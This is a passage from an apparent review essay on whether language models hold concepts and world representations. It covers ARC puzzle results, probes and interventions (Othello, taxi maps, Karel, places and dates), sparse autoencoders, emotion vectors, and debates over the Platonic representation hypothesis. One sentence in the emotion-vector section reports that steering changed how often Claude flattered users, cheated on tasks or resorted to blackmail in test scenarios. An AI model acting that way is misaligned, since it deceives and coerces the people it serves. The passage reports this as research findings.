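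On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the same models passed all five tests only 1 to 8 percent of the time. Exposure to the public puzzles had probably helped the models. Claude Opus 4.6 and o3, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-5.4, reportedly trained on them. But Beger and colleagues also think the new puzzles are somewhat harder. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the normal way, and did not measure how people would do on the other five tests. Most people who can solve a grid puzzle could not write a computer program for it, so they would fail the full set too.

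The models mostly ran with little time for reasoning, and stronger ones have appeared since. The study also did not directly test the models on sonnets or the sunk cost fallacy, because it replaced the original concepts with rules that the models had to learn during the test. Still, it shows that the gap between one use of a rule and several uses remained in leading models in 2026.

### What a failure shows

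*Representation in large language models* explains why neither success nor failure on a task shows whether a system has an internal representation. Maha, for example, may have a map of a city and still arrive late because of roadworks. Or she may have no map and arrive on time by following a simple rule about turning right, until someone blocks one of the turns. To find out whether she has a map, you have to change the route more than once and look at the pattern of her mistakes.

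People also make many mistakes on tasks they understand. In H-ARC, a study of about 1,700 people solving ARC puzzles, Beger and colleagues found wrong answers for 374 of the 400 public puzzles, with an average of more than eight per puzzle. These mistakes don't show that people lack the concept of "inside", because people also lose track, misread the examples or click on the wrong square. A fair test would give people and models the same instructions, examples and time, and compare the kinds of mistakes as well as the number.

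Researchers can give a model the same problem twice without it remembering the first attempt, which is hard to do with people. GPT-5.4 passed all five of Beger and colleagues' tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another. It passed all five in both runs on 146 puzzles, and in only one of the runs on 81. Luck could explain some of these 81 passes, but a model is unlikely to pass five different tests by luck. For most of the 81, it is more likely that the model could work out the rule but did not always manage to apply it.

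On an ability-based account, a model that applies a concept correctly only some of the time has part of the concept, and its pass rate measures how much. On a model-based account, GPT-5.4 might have the right representation in both the passed and failed runs but use it only in the passed one. The two accounts predict different internal states during the failed run, and test scores don't measure those states.

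## What is represented inside the models

Researchers can record every number that an open model computes, but working out what the numbers represent is harder. Even a small model has hundreds of unlabeled numbers for each position in a text, and anyone who searches that many for a pattern will probably find one, whether or not the model uses it. Much of the debate about what models represent is therefore about how to rule out patterns that the model doesn't use.

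### Probes and interventions

A probe estimates some fact about the input from a model's internal state h. A *linear* probe can only multiply each number in the state by a weight and add up the results:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here ŷ is the estimate, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose a model's states had only two numbers, and a probe for the latitude of cities had weights of 10 and 5 and a constant of 20. If the state at the name "Oslo" is (3, 2), the estimate is 10 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 20 = 60 degrees north, which is about right. If the state at "Budapest" is (2, 1.5), the estimate is 47.5 degrees, which is also right. To find the weights, researchers take many cities with known latitudes yᵢ and minimise

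Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λΣwⱼ²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training cities. Researchers then test the probe on cities outside the training set. They often report R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

A probe can score well even if the model doesn't represent latitude. The probe may compute latitude from simpler information, or the input words may be enough to predict it without any processing by the model. As controls, researchers try the same probe on a network with random, untrained weights, or scramble the labels so that each city has another city's latitude. If the score barely drops, the original score is not evidence of anything the model learned.

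Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the network's state contains the information. Budapest's latitude, for example, might be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. An intervention tests this by changing the state and checking how the output changes. Adding (1, 0.5) to the state at "Budapest" moves the probe's latitude estimate from 47.5 to 60 degrees. If the model then describes Budapest's winter days as being as short as Oslo's, later layers must be using those numbers. Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough change may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

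### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known use of both methods involves Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on lists of moves such as "E3", from 20 million games of random legal play. The model started with no information about the rules, and its input did not mark squares such as B4 and C4 as neighbours.

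After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal states. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got only 1.7 percent wrong at the model's best layer, compared with about 25 percent when applied to an untrained network. Stronger evidence came from changing the internal state until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then comparing the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting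 both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, against 2.68 if the change had not affected its predictions. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 against 2.59. The model could not have seen those boards in training, so it must have been working out moves from its internal record of the discs.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained them to classify each disc as black or white, but the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on those labels were right more than 99 percent of the time, and adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the internal state changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method. A probe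 may therefore fail because researchers were looking for the wrong feature.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the test from one small network to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in very similar ways.

**Rules or heuristics.** Researchers disagree about whether the Othello model understands the game in anything like the way a player does. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of a game, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may be using shortcuts that do not need every disc. It still used the board, though, since changing its internal representation of the board in late positions changed the moves, with an average of only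 0.11 errors.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, examined individual parts of the network and found many narrow rules, each about a few squares. One such rule might be that if a player has just played A4, and the discs on B4 and C4 are in a certain arrangement, those two discs have changed colour. On this reading, the network's accurate representation of the board comes from many local rules that together almost always give the right answer. A person who has learned Othello has one general rule, which would work just as well on a board of 100 squares.

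The probe and intervention results fit both readings equally well, since a bag of heuristics can still produce an internal board that controls the model's moves. The readings differ on how the model computes the board, and therefore on how well it should handle cases unlike its training data.

### Street maps and orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. Nearly every turn the models produced was legal. But when the researchers drew the street map that the models' routes implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them running over other streets at impossible angles.

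One of their tests relies on the fact that where you can go next depends on where you are, not how you got there. If two routes end at the same junction, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both, but the taxi models often did not. They also performed badly on detours. When the researchers forced a small share of wrong turns, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about two thirds. On the same kind of test for Othello, a model trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did poorly. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

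In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. Newton explained orbits by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

If the model had learned this law, it should have needed little extra training to predict the force on a planet. The researchers gave it that training and then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions for each sample of solar systems. The formulas made no physical sense and changed from one sample to another.

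Both studies used small, specialised networks. A chatbot's training text includes Newton's law many times, and the chatbot can apply the law to problems stated in words, so we can't infer from the orbit result what a chatbot would do. But the result refutes a common argument for understanding, that a network which predicts something well enough must have found the process that generates it. The transformer was much more like LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, than its accuracy suggested.

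### A robot's position in a program

Computer programs are a useful middle case between games and ordinary language because they are text with an exact meaning. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The programs used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick up a marker. Before each program came five pairs of grids, written as text, that showed the world before and after the program ran. The model learned only to predict the next token, and by the end of training it could write a correct program for 92.4 percent of new sets of grids.

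Jin and Rinard probed a language model's internal states while it wrote programs to control a robot. They tested for the robot's position, the direction it would be facing, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The training text never contained these intermediate facts. The average score across all three was 63 percent for a linear probe and 82 percent for a probe with two extra layers. Over the second half of training, this score rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

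Jin and Rinard tested whether the model stored only a list of the commands so far and the probe had learned to work out the positions from them. They changed what the commands meant, so that in one version "turn right" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left". They then ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting positions from the same internal states. If the states contained only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones, but they did worse. Probes with one extra layer scored 67 percent under the new meanings, compared with 79 percent under the original ones. Probes with two extra layers scored 76 percent, compared with 82 percent.

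The states therefore contained something specific to the real meanings of the commands, but a powerful probe could make up much of the difference by itself. Jin and Rinard call this method an intervention, but they changed only the meanings of the commands and not the model's states, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used the robot's position when choosing the next command.

It also answers only part of Bender and Koller's thought experiment about Java. Their imagined model was given no sample inputs or outputs, while Jin and Rinard's was given five of each for every program, always in the same format. Bender and Koller had conceded that such examples, in the form of unit tests, might be enough if a developer first equipped the learner to interpret them. Jin and Rinard show that this preparation is unnecessary, since an ordinary transformer learned by itself how the grids related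 to the commands. Whether a model could learn what programs do from code alone remains open.

### Places and dates

Ordinary text mentions real places and people, so a model's internal states can be checked against facts about them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the base Llama 2 models, which were trained only on text, without human feedback. In the largest model, linear probes recovered latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.91 and year of death with an R² of 0.84. The probes were more accurate on larger models. They did worst on landmarks within New York City, with an R² of 0.36 at best, probably because many of them are obscure.

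Gurnee and Tegmark noted that this result could be misleading. A model might record only that the Louvre is in France, and the probe could learn where France is from the coordinates in its training data. To test this, they removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and tested the probe on places in that country. Its estimates got worse but stayed well above chance. The probe typically put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map, in coordinates that the probe has to convert.

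In the smallest model, they also found a single neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing it at different values while the model completed sentences such as "… was written in 19" changed the predicted decade, so the neuron can affect an answer about dates. They did not run an equivalent test for the map.

A simpler explanation is that places in the same region appear near similar words in text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much this explains by replacing the model's states with static word vectors, an older kind that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so no network processes the name. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the vectors. The table compares the static vectors with Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model on places and people for which Wikipedia-based vectors also exist.

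| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| One vector for each Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The word vectors contain clues to a place's location that do not amount to a map. For example, the names of places farther east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the names of places farther west had vectors closer to those of American universities.

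Llama 2 is clearly better on places, but most of its advantage comes from putting them in the right country. A predictor given only each place's country would reach an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama 2's latitude estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true values, and it could barely put historical figures from the same century in order. When Barenholtz removed a whole continent from the probe's training data, every method did worse than guessing the average position.

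The comparison slightly favors the Wikipedia vectors, because they already specify which Paris or Washington a name refers to, while Llama 2 has to work that out. Still, the R² of 0.91 is much weaker evidence of an internal map than it first appears. The comparison is also evidence against the claim that text carries no information about the world. If even an average of word vectors contains a city's rough position, then the way people use words clearly reflects the world, and a learner can recover part of that information from text alone.

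### Colours and directions

Søgaard's imagined radio matches colour words to colours by the shape of the two maps, so it only works if the map of words learned from text has a similar shape to the map of colours. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, including Søgaard, measured how well the shapes agree. For the colours, they used a chart of 330 samples, each named by 51 people, and CIELAB, a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. For the words, they used the internal states of three early models, including BERT, for the 18 most common colour terms.

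The first comparison, representational similarity analysis, found a correlation of at most 0.26 between BERT's rankings of which colours are alike and the rankings from human vision, which is low but unlikely to be chance. The second trained a linear map from the words' states to the colour space. The map explained about 75 percent of the variation, after subtracting what the same method achieved on scrambled colours. But simple counts of which words occur near each colour word reached 70 to 72 percent, so, as with places, most of what a probe could find was already in those counts. The fit was also closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

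Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could use such structure after being given a few examples. They put the examples in the prompt and did not probe internal states. One example was a grid of zeros with a single 1 near the right-hand edge, followed by the word "right". In the hardest version, a model might be given examples of north and east and then have to name south or west, or be given mostly reds and then have to name a blue from its colour code.

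GPT-3's training data could have included grids and colour codes, so the researchers also rotated each world. Rotation changes what each word refers to but preserves the relations between the words. A model that relies on those relations should do equally well in a rotated world, and badly in one where the words are scattered at random. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right for words that had not appeared in the examples.

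| Words | Real world | Rotated world | Scrambled world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3's scores were low, even with lenient marking that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", and the smaller GPT-2 models were close to guessing on directions. But rotation barely changed GPT-3's scores, while scrambling more than halved most of them, as expected if the model was extending a structure it already had. This suggests that a few examples can attach part of a domain to a new setting, and that the relations between the words help with the rest. However, the "world" in these tests was also text, so a model that learned from a prompt which way is north on a grid of zeros had still not connected the word to a direction in the physical world.

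### Features in large deployed models

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for a model's features without a list of candidates. It rebuilds each internal state h as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature. At any moment, nearly all the strengths are zero. Training minimises the error in rebuilding h plus a penalty on the total strength. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the collection contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild h exactly by using the first two directions with strengths of 3 and 4, or the third alone with a strength of 5. The total strength is 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the penalty is smaller for the single feature. Researchers then look at the texts that activate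 each feature most and try to say what those texts have in common. Chlapanis and colleagues used this method to find features related to the senses and to social matters in Google's Gemma models.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and extracted millions of features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and other languages, and also to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on the model's responses to text. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In a later Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the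 processing used the same features for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features, the model gave a synonym instead, in the language of the question.

A feature that responds to a bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of it is much closer to a concept than a record of the English words that appear near the name would be. But Claude was trained on images as well as text, so the bridge feature doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

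Researchers use autoencoders partly because they generally expect a feature to be spread over many neurons rather than confined to one. However, besides the neuron for release dates, Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in Llama 2 that track where places are. They compare these with the "region" neurons that Gabriel Goh and colleagues found in 2021 in models that handle both images and text. Llama 2 developed its neurons while being trained only to predict the next token.

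Concepts that are spread over many neurons may also overlap. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught several open models about concepts with invented names. They took real facts, such as that dogs can run, and replaced "dog" with a made-up word. The models learned a concept less well alongside 100 similar concepts than alongside 100 unrelated ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the right answer was 0.78 with similar concepts and 0.89 with unrelated ones. We would expect this interference if similar concepts shared some parts of the model.

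### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of one family of concepts in a commercial model. The Anthropic researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each. Each story was about a character who feels the emotion, but could not use the word or its synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over an emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left a vector for that emotion.

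These vectors also responded to situations that nobody had labelled. A message about a dog's death activated the "sad" vector, and one about a break-in activated the "afraid" vector. To check that the vectors were not just responding to typical vocabulary, the researchers kept the wording nearly the same and changed a number. In "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

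The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the model's behavior. They had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to calculate an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most when added. Similar interventions changed how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in test scenarios.

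Barenholtz also tried the word-vector comparison here, using stories on 12 emotions from another team that had followed the same method. Averages of word vectors picked the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of new stories, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. Stories that are not allowed to use the word "grief" can still mention funerals and tears, so a probe's ability to tell the stories apart is weak evidence of an emotion concept. But averages of word vectors cannot explain the results with the changing dose or the changed preferences, as Barenholtz acknowledges, and these are the most important parts of the study.

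Researchers disagree about whether the word "emotion" suits these vectors. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the vectors' main axes resemble two that psychologists use for human feelings: how pleasant a feeling is and how stirred up a person feels. But *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions lack such uniform signatures in the brain and, unlike the vectors, reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. Sofroniew and colleagues make no claim about experience. The objection matters less to the question of concepts, since a person can have the concept of grief without grieving. The vectors sort situations, respond to what a situation implies and influence choices, which is most of what having a concept involves. But Claude's training included images and human feedback as well as text, so the study cannot show which stage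 produced the vectors.

### Structure that models encode but do not use

The emotion vectors affected Claude's behaviour, but other structures seem to have little effect even when they are easy to find. Core Francisco Park and colleagues gave language models long lists of ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird". Each word was followed by one of its neighbours on a hidden grid. As the list grew, the models' internal states for the words took on the shape of the grid. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) reports that Lepori and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect and found that the models largely failed to use the structure they had encoded.

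A researcher who only probed those models would have concluded that they had a map of the grid. On a model-based account of understanding, the right representation must also affect what the system does. The finding also makes it more plausible that GPT-5.4 had encoded the right rule even in its failed runs on the coloured-grid puzzles. Outside researchers cannot check this because OpenAI does not give them access to the model's internal states.

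## Whether text-trained and image-trained models find the same structure

The colour study by Abdou and colleagues compared a language model's representations of colour words with human vision. A broader test compares language models trained only on text with networks trained only on images. If both kinds of network represent the same things as similar, the most likely explanation is that text and images record the same world, and that a network can learn some of that world's structure from either.

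### One world behind words and pictures

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) predicts that this agreement will grow. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger and learn from more varied data, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, text and images are two sets of shadows, and networks that learn from either should come to represent the things that cast them.

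Huh and colleagues expect models to find the same structure mainly because a representation has to satisfy more constraints as the number of tasks grows, which leaves fewer representations that work. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks favour simple solutions, which should keep two large networks from learning needlessly different representations. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law doesn't refute this argument, because Huh and colleagues exclude systems built for one narrow purpose.

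They also prove convergence for an idealised world made up of separate events. A learner in this world has to tell which observations occur close together in time. For the best such learner, the similarity of two observations a and b is

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose that lightning and umbrellas each turn up in 1 percent of moments, and both turn up in 0.5 percent. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only 0.01 percent, so the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one word. The pictures of lightning and umbrellas then coincide exactly as often as the words do, and a learner that gets only pictures arrives at the same 3.9 as a learner that gets only words.

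Real text and images do not satisfy this assumption. Huh and colleagues cite a total solar eclipse, which words may fail to convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture captures. They therefore expect text-trained and image-trained networks to agree only as far as the text and images contain the same information. In one of their tests, the two kinds of network agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

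### Counting shared neighbours

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues give captions to a language model and the matching pictures to a vision model. For each item i, they find the k items with the most similar representations in each model, and count how many appear on both lists. The *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the average share:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, and Nₖᴬ(i) and Nₖᴮ(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in models A and B. The table shows the calculation for an invented example with five captioned pictures and k = 1.

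| Item | Nearest picture in the vision model | Nearest caption in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat on a lawn | Dog on a lawn | Dog on a lawn | 1 |
| A dog on a lawn | Cat on a lawn | Cat on a lawn | 1 |
| A red bus | Red rose | Green bus | 0 |
| A green bus | Red bus | Red bus | 1 |
| A red rose | Red bus | Cat on a lawn | 0 |

The overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. If one model's neighbours were random, each would have a one in four chance of matching the other model's, so the expected overlap would be 0.25. In general, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1) for n items with k neighbours each.

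Huh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item in language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, including DINOv2, which Meta trained only on images. But the overlap reached only 0.16, which means that about 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models on average, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

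### Correcting for chance

A rising similarity score can be misleading, because larger models can score higher without any real agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, which raises some similarity scores by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, so a deeper model has more chances to get a high score by luck.

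Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and then repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took as their threshold a score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled runs exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score falls below the threshold. For instance, an observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

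They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using the same kind of Wikipedia data. One of their measures was *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two models' similarities across all pairs of items at once. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. However, the exact distances to those neighbours differed between the models. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

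In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA. Shuffled captions produce the highest CKA in layers whose states vary in many independent directions. When researchers take the best score over all layers, those layers set the threshold, even if the best real match is in another layer. If the threshold grows faster with model size than the real score does, the corrected score can fall even as the models agree more. The table shows how CKA changed with model size in four families of language models, where 1 means it always rose and −1 means it always fell.

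| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead used the middle or last layer throughout, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that it is still an open question whether models converge on an overall layout.

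Their results also raise a problem for the claim about neighbours. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values in the representations before comparing them. Without this step, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap. The claim that networks are converging on reality is less convincing if it depends on how researchers treat a few extreme values. The model families are also small, and LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend within them to be statistically reliable.

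### Agreement in larger samples

A set of five pictures, or even 1,024, contains few candidates for nearest neighbour. In the invented example, the nearest neighbour of the cat on the lawn is the dog on the lawn in both models. If we add a rabbit on a lawn and a cat on a bed, the nearest neighbour may become the rabbit in the vision model, because the scene looks the same, and the other cat in the language model. Both matches are reasonable, but the two models no longer have the same nearest neighbour.

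Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found this effect on a large scale in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with the text-only model OpenLLaMA, and increased the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between the two models' nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. The fall therefore reflects a difference between what the text-trained and image-trained models had learned, as well as the difficulty of the test.

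The overlap between text and images stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1 percent of the pool. In a pool of a million, that is 10,000 items, so two models can agree on a broad category while ordering its members differently. The ten neighbours that Huh and colleagues used were also about 1 percent of their sample, so Koepke and colleagues think the original study measured coarse agreement.

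Shi and colleagues reply that a larger pool with a fixed k compares the models at shorter distances, so at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale. As the pool in their own test grew to 16,384 photographs, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell much more slowly between two vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. These results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues, and the two teams differ mainly over whether the fall is evidence against a shared representation or shows that agreement has to be measured at a stated scale.

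A short caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, so the language model may have had too little to work with. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Agreement rose with caption length only up to 100 to 250 words. It reached 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent by representational similarity analysis, which ranks all the distances.

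When Koepke and colleagues compared only pictures from the same category, agreement between text-trained and image-trained models reached 77 to 85 percent of the level between two vision models. So with a detailed enough description, a language model can order the members of a category much as a vision model does. This result fits poorly with their description of the shared structure as coarse.

The researchers also tested whether better language models still agree more with vision models, using 55 models, some of them recent. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off instead of continuing the earlier trend. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The researchers used only vision models from the DINOv2 family, so better vision models might still increase agreement.

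### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are close, while CKA is global and depends on how similar the items are. The paper instead uses a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. For 1,024 pictures, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of these links that appear in both models' trees.

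They tested 204 pairs of models on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. After correction for chance, every pair agreed on more links than expected, and larger models generally agreed on more. They then made each shared link count for less if the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log Dᴬ − log Dᴮ| / τ)

where Dᴬ and Dᴮ are the lengths, measured relative to each model's own typical distances, and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths are 0.50 and 0.55, the link keeps 91 percent of its weight at τ = 1, 39 percent at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. Across all pairs of models, agreement on the trees fell to 83, 35 and 5.5 percent of its original level at these settings, and agreement on neighbours fell about as fast. The advantage of larger models also faded. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much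 less on how far apart they are.

The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is weaker than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared. The models usually shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but the number showed no clear increase with model size. Shi and colleagues also tested whether one model's distances were a stretched version of the other's, with the order intact. Allowing for such stretching explained almost nothing more than simple rescaling did, so the models order many distances differently.

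All four 2026 studies find that text-trained and image-trained models agree more than chance about which things are close. This kind of agreement matters most for concepts, because sorting things into kinds depends on which things are alike and rarely on exact distances. But the agreement is weakest among very similar things, and being able to tell a strawberry from a car does not guarantee being able to tell it from a raspberry.

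### Telling a text-only model to "see"

These comparisons use the states a language model computes while reading a caption. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), co-written by two of the researchers behind the Platonic hypothesis, tested whether a language model's states would match a vision model's more closely if it first wrote about what the caption describes. The researchers gave captions to Qwen3 models, which they describe as trained only on text, and asked the models to imagine seeing or hearing the scene. The models wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged the models' internal states over those tokens.

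When a language model wrote a continuation of a caption, its agreement with DINOv2, an image-trained model, rose even if the prompt didn't mention seeing or hearing. Asking the largest model to "see" the caption raised this agreement further and lowered its agreement with an audio model, while asking it to "hear" the caption had the opposite effect. One caption was about *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included captions about a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With "see", the model described the rice, the egg and toppings such as shrimp, and the nearest neighbours were captions about other foods.

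The effect depends on details that suit the scene, not just on visual vocabulary. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered agreement with the vision model, and so did replacing the visual and other sensory words in the language model's text with neutral ones.

Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a hidden visual structure that the right prompt can bring out. But the cue "see" raised agreement only when the model wrote something, and lowered it when the model just read the prompt and caption. A more modest explanation is that the model has learned from text what fried rice looks like, and that its states reflect this once it has written the details down. That would fit Chlapanis and colleagues' finding that models can rate the sensory side of a word but often leave it out when listing properties. The practical benefit was small. When a 14-billion-parameter model answered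 questions about pictures from their captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the pictures raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1 out of 100.

### Matching words to pictures without examples

If the two maps are similar enough, Søgaard's radio method should work for pictures as well as colours. Applying it to pictures comes close to the photograph test that Bender and Koller expected models to fail.

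Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted such matching with 33 vision models and 27 language models on four datasets. For each category, such as "cat", they averaged a vision model's representations of the pictures and, separately, a language model's representations of the descriptions. They then looked for the assignment π of words to picture categories that makes the two sets of similarities fit best:

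minimise Σᵢⱼ l(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j))

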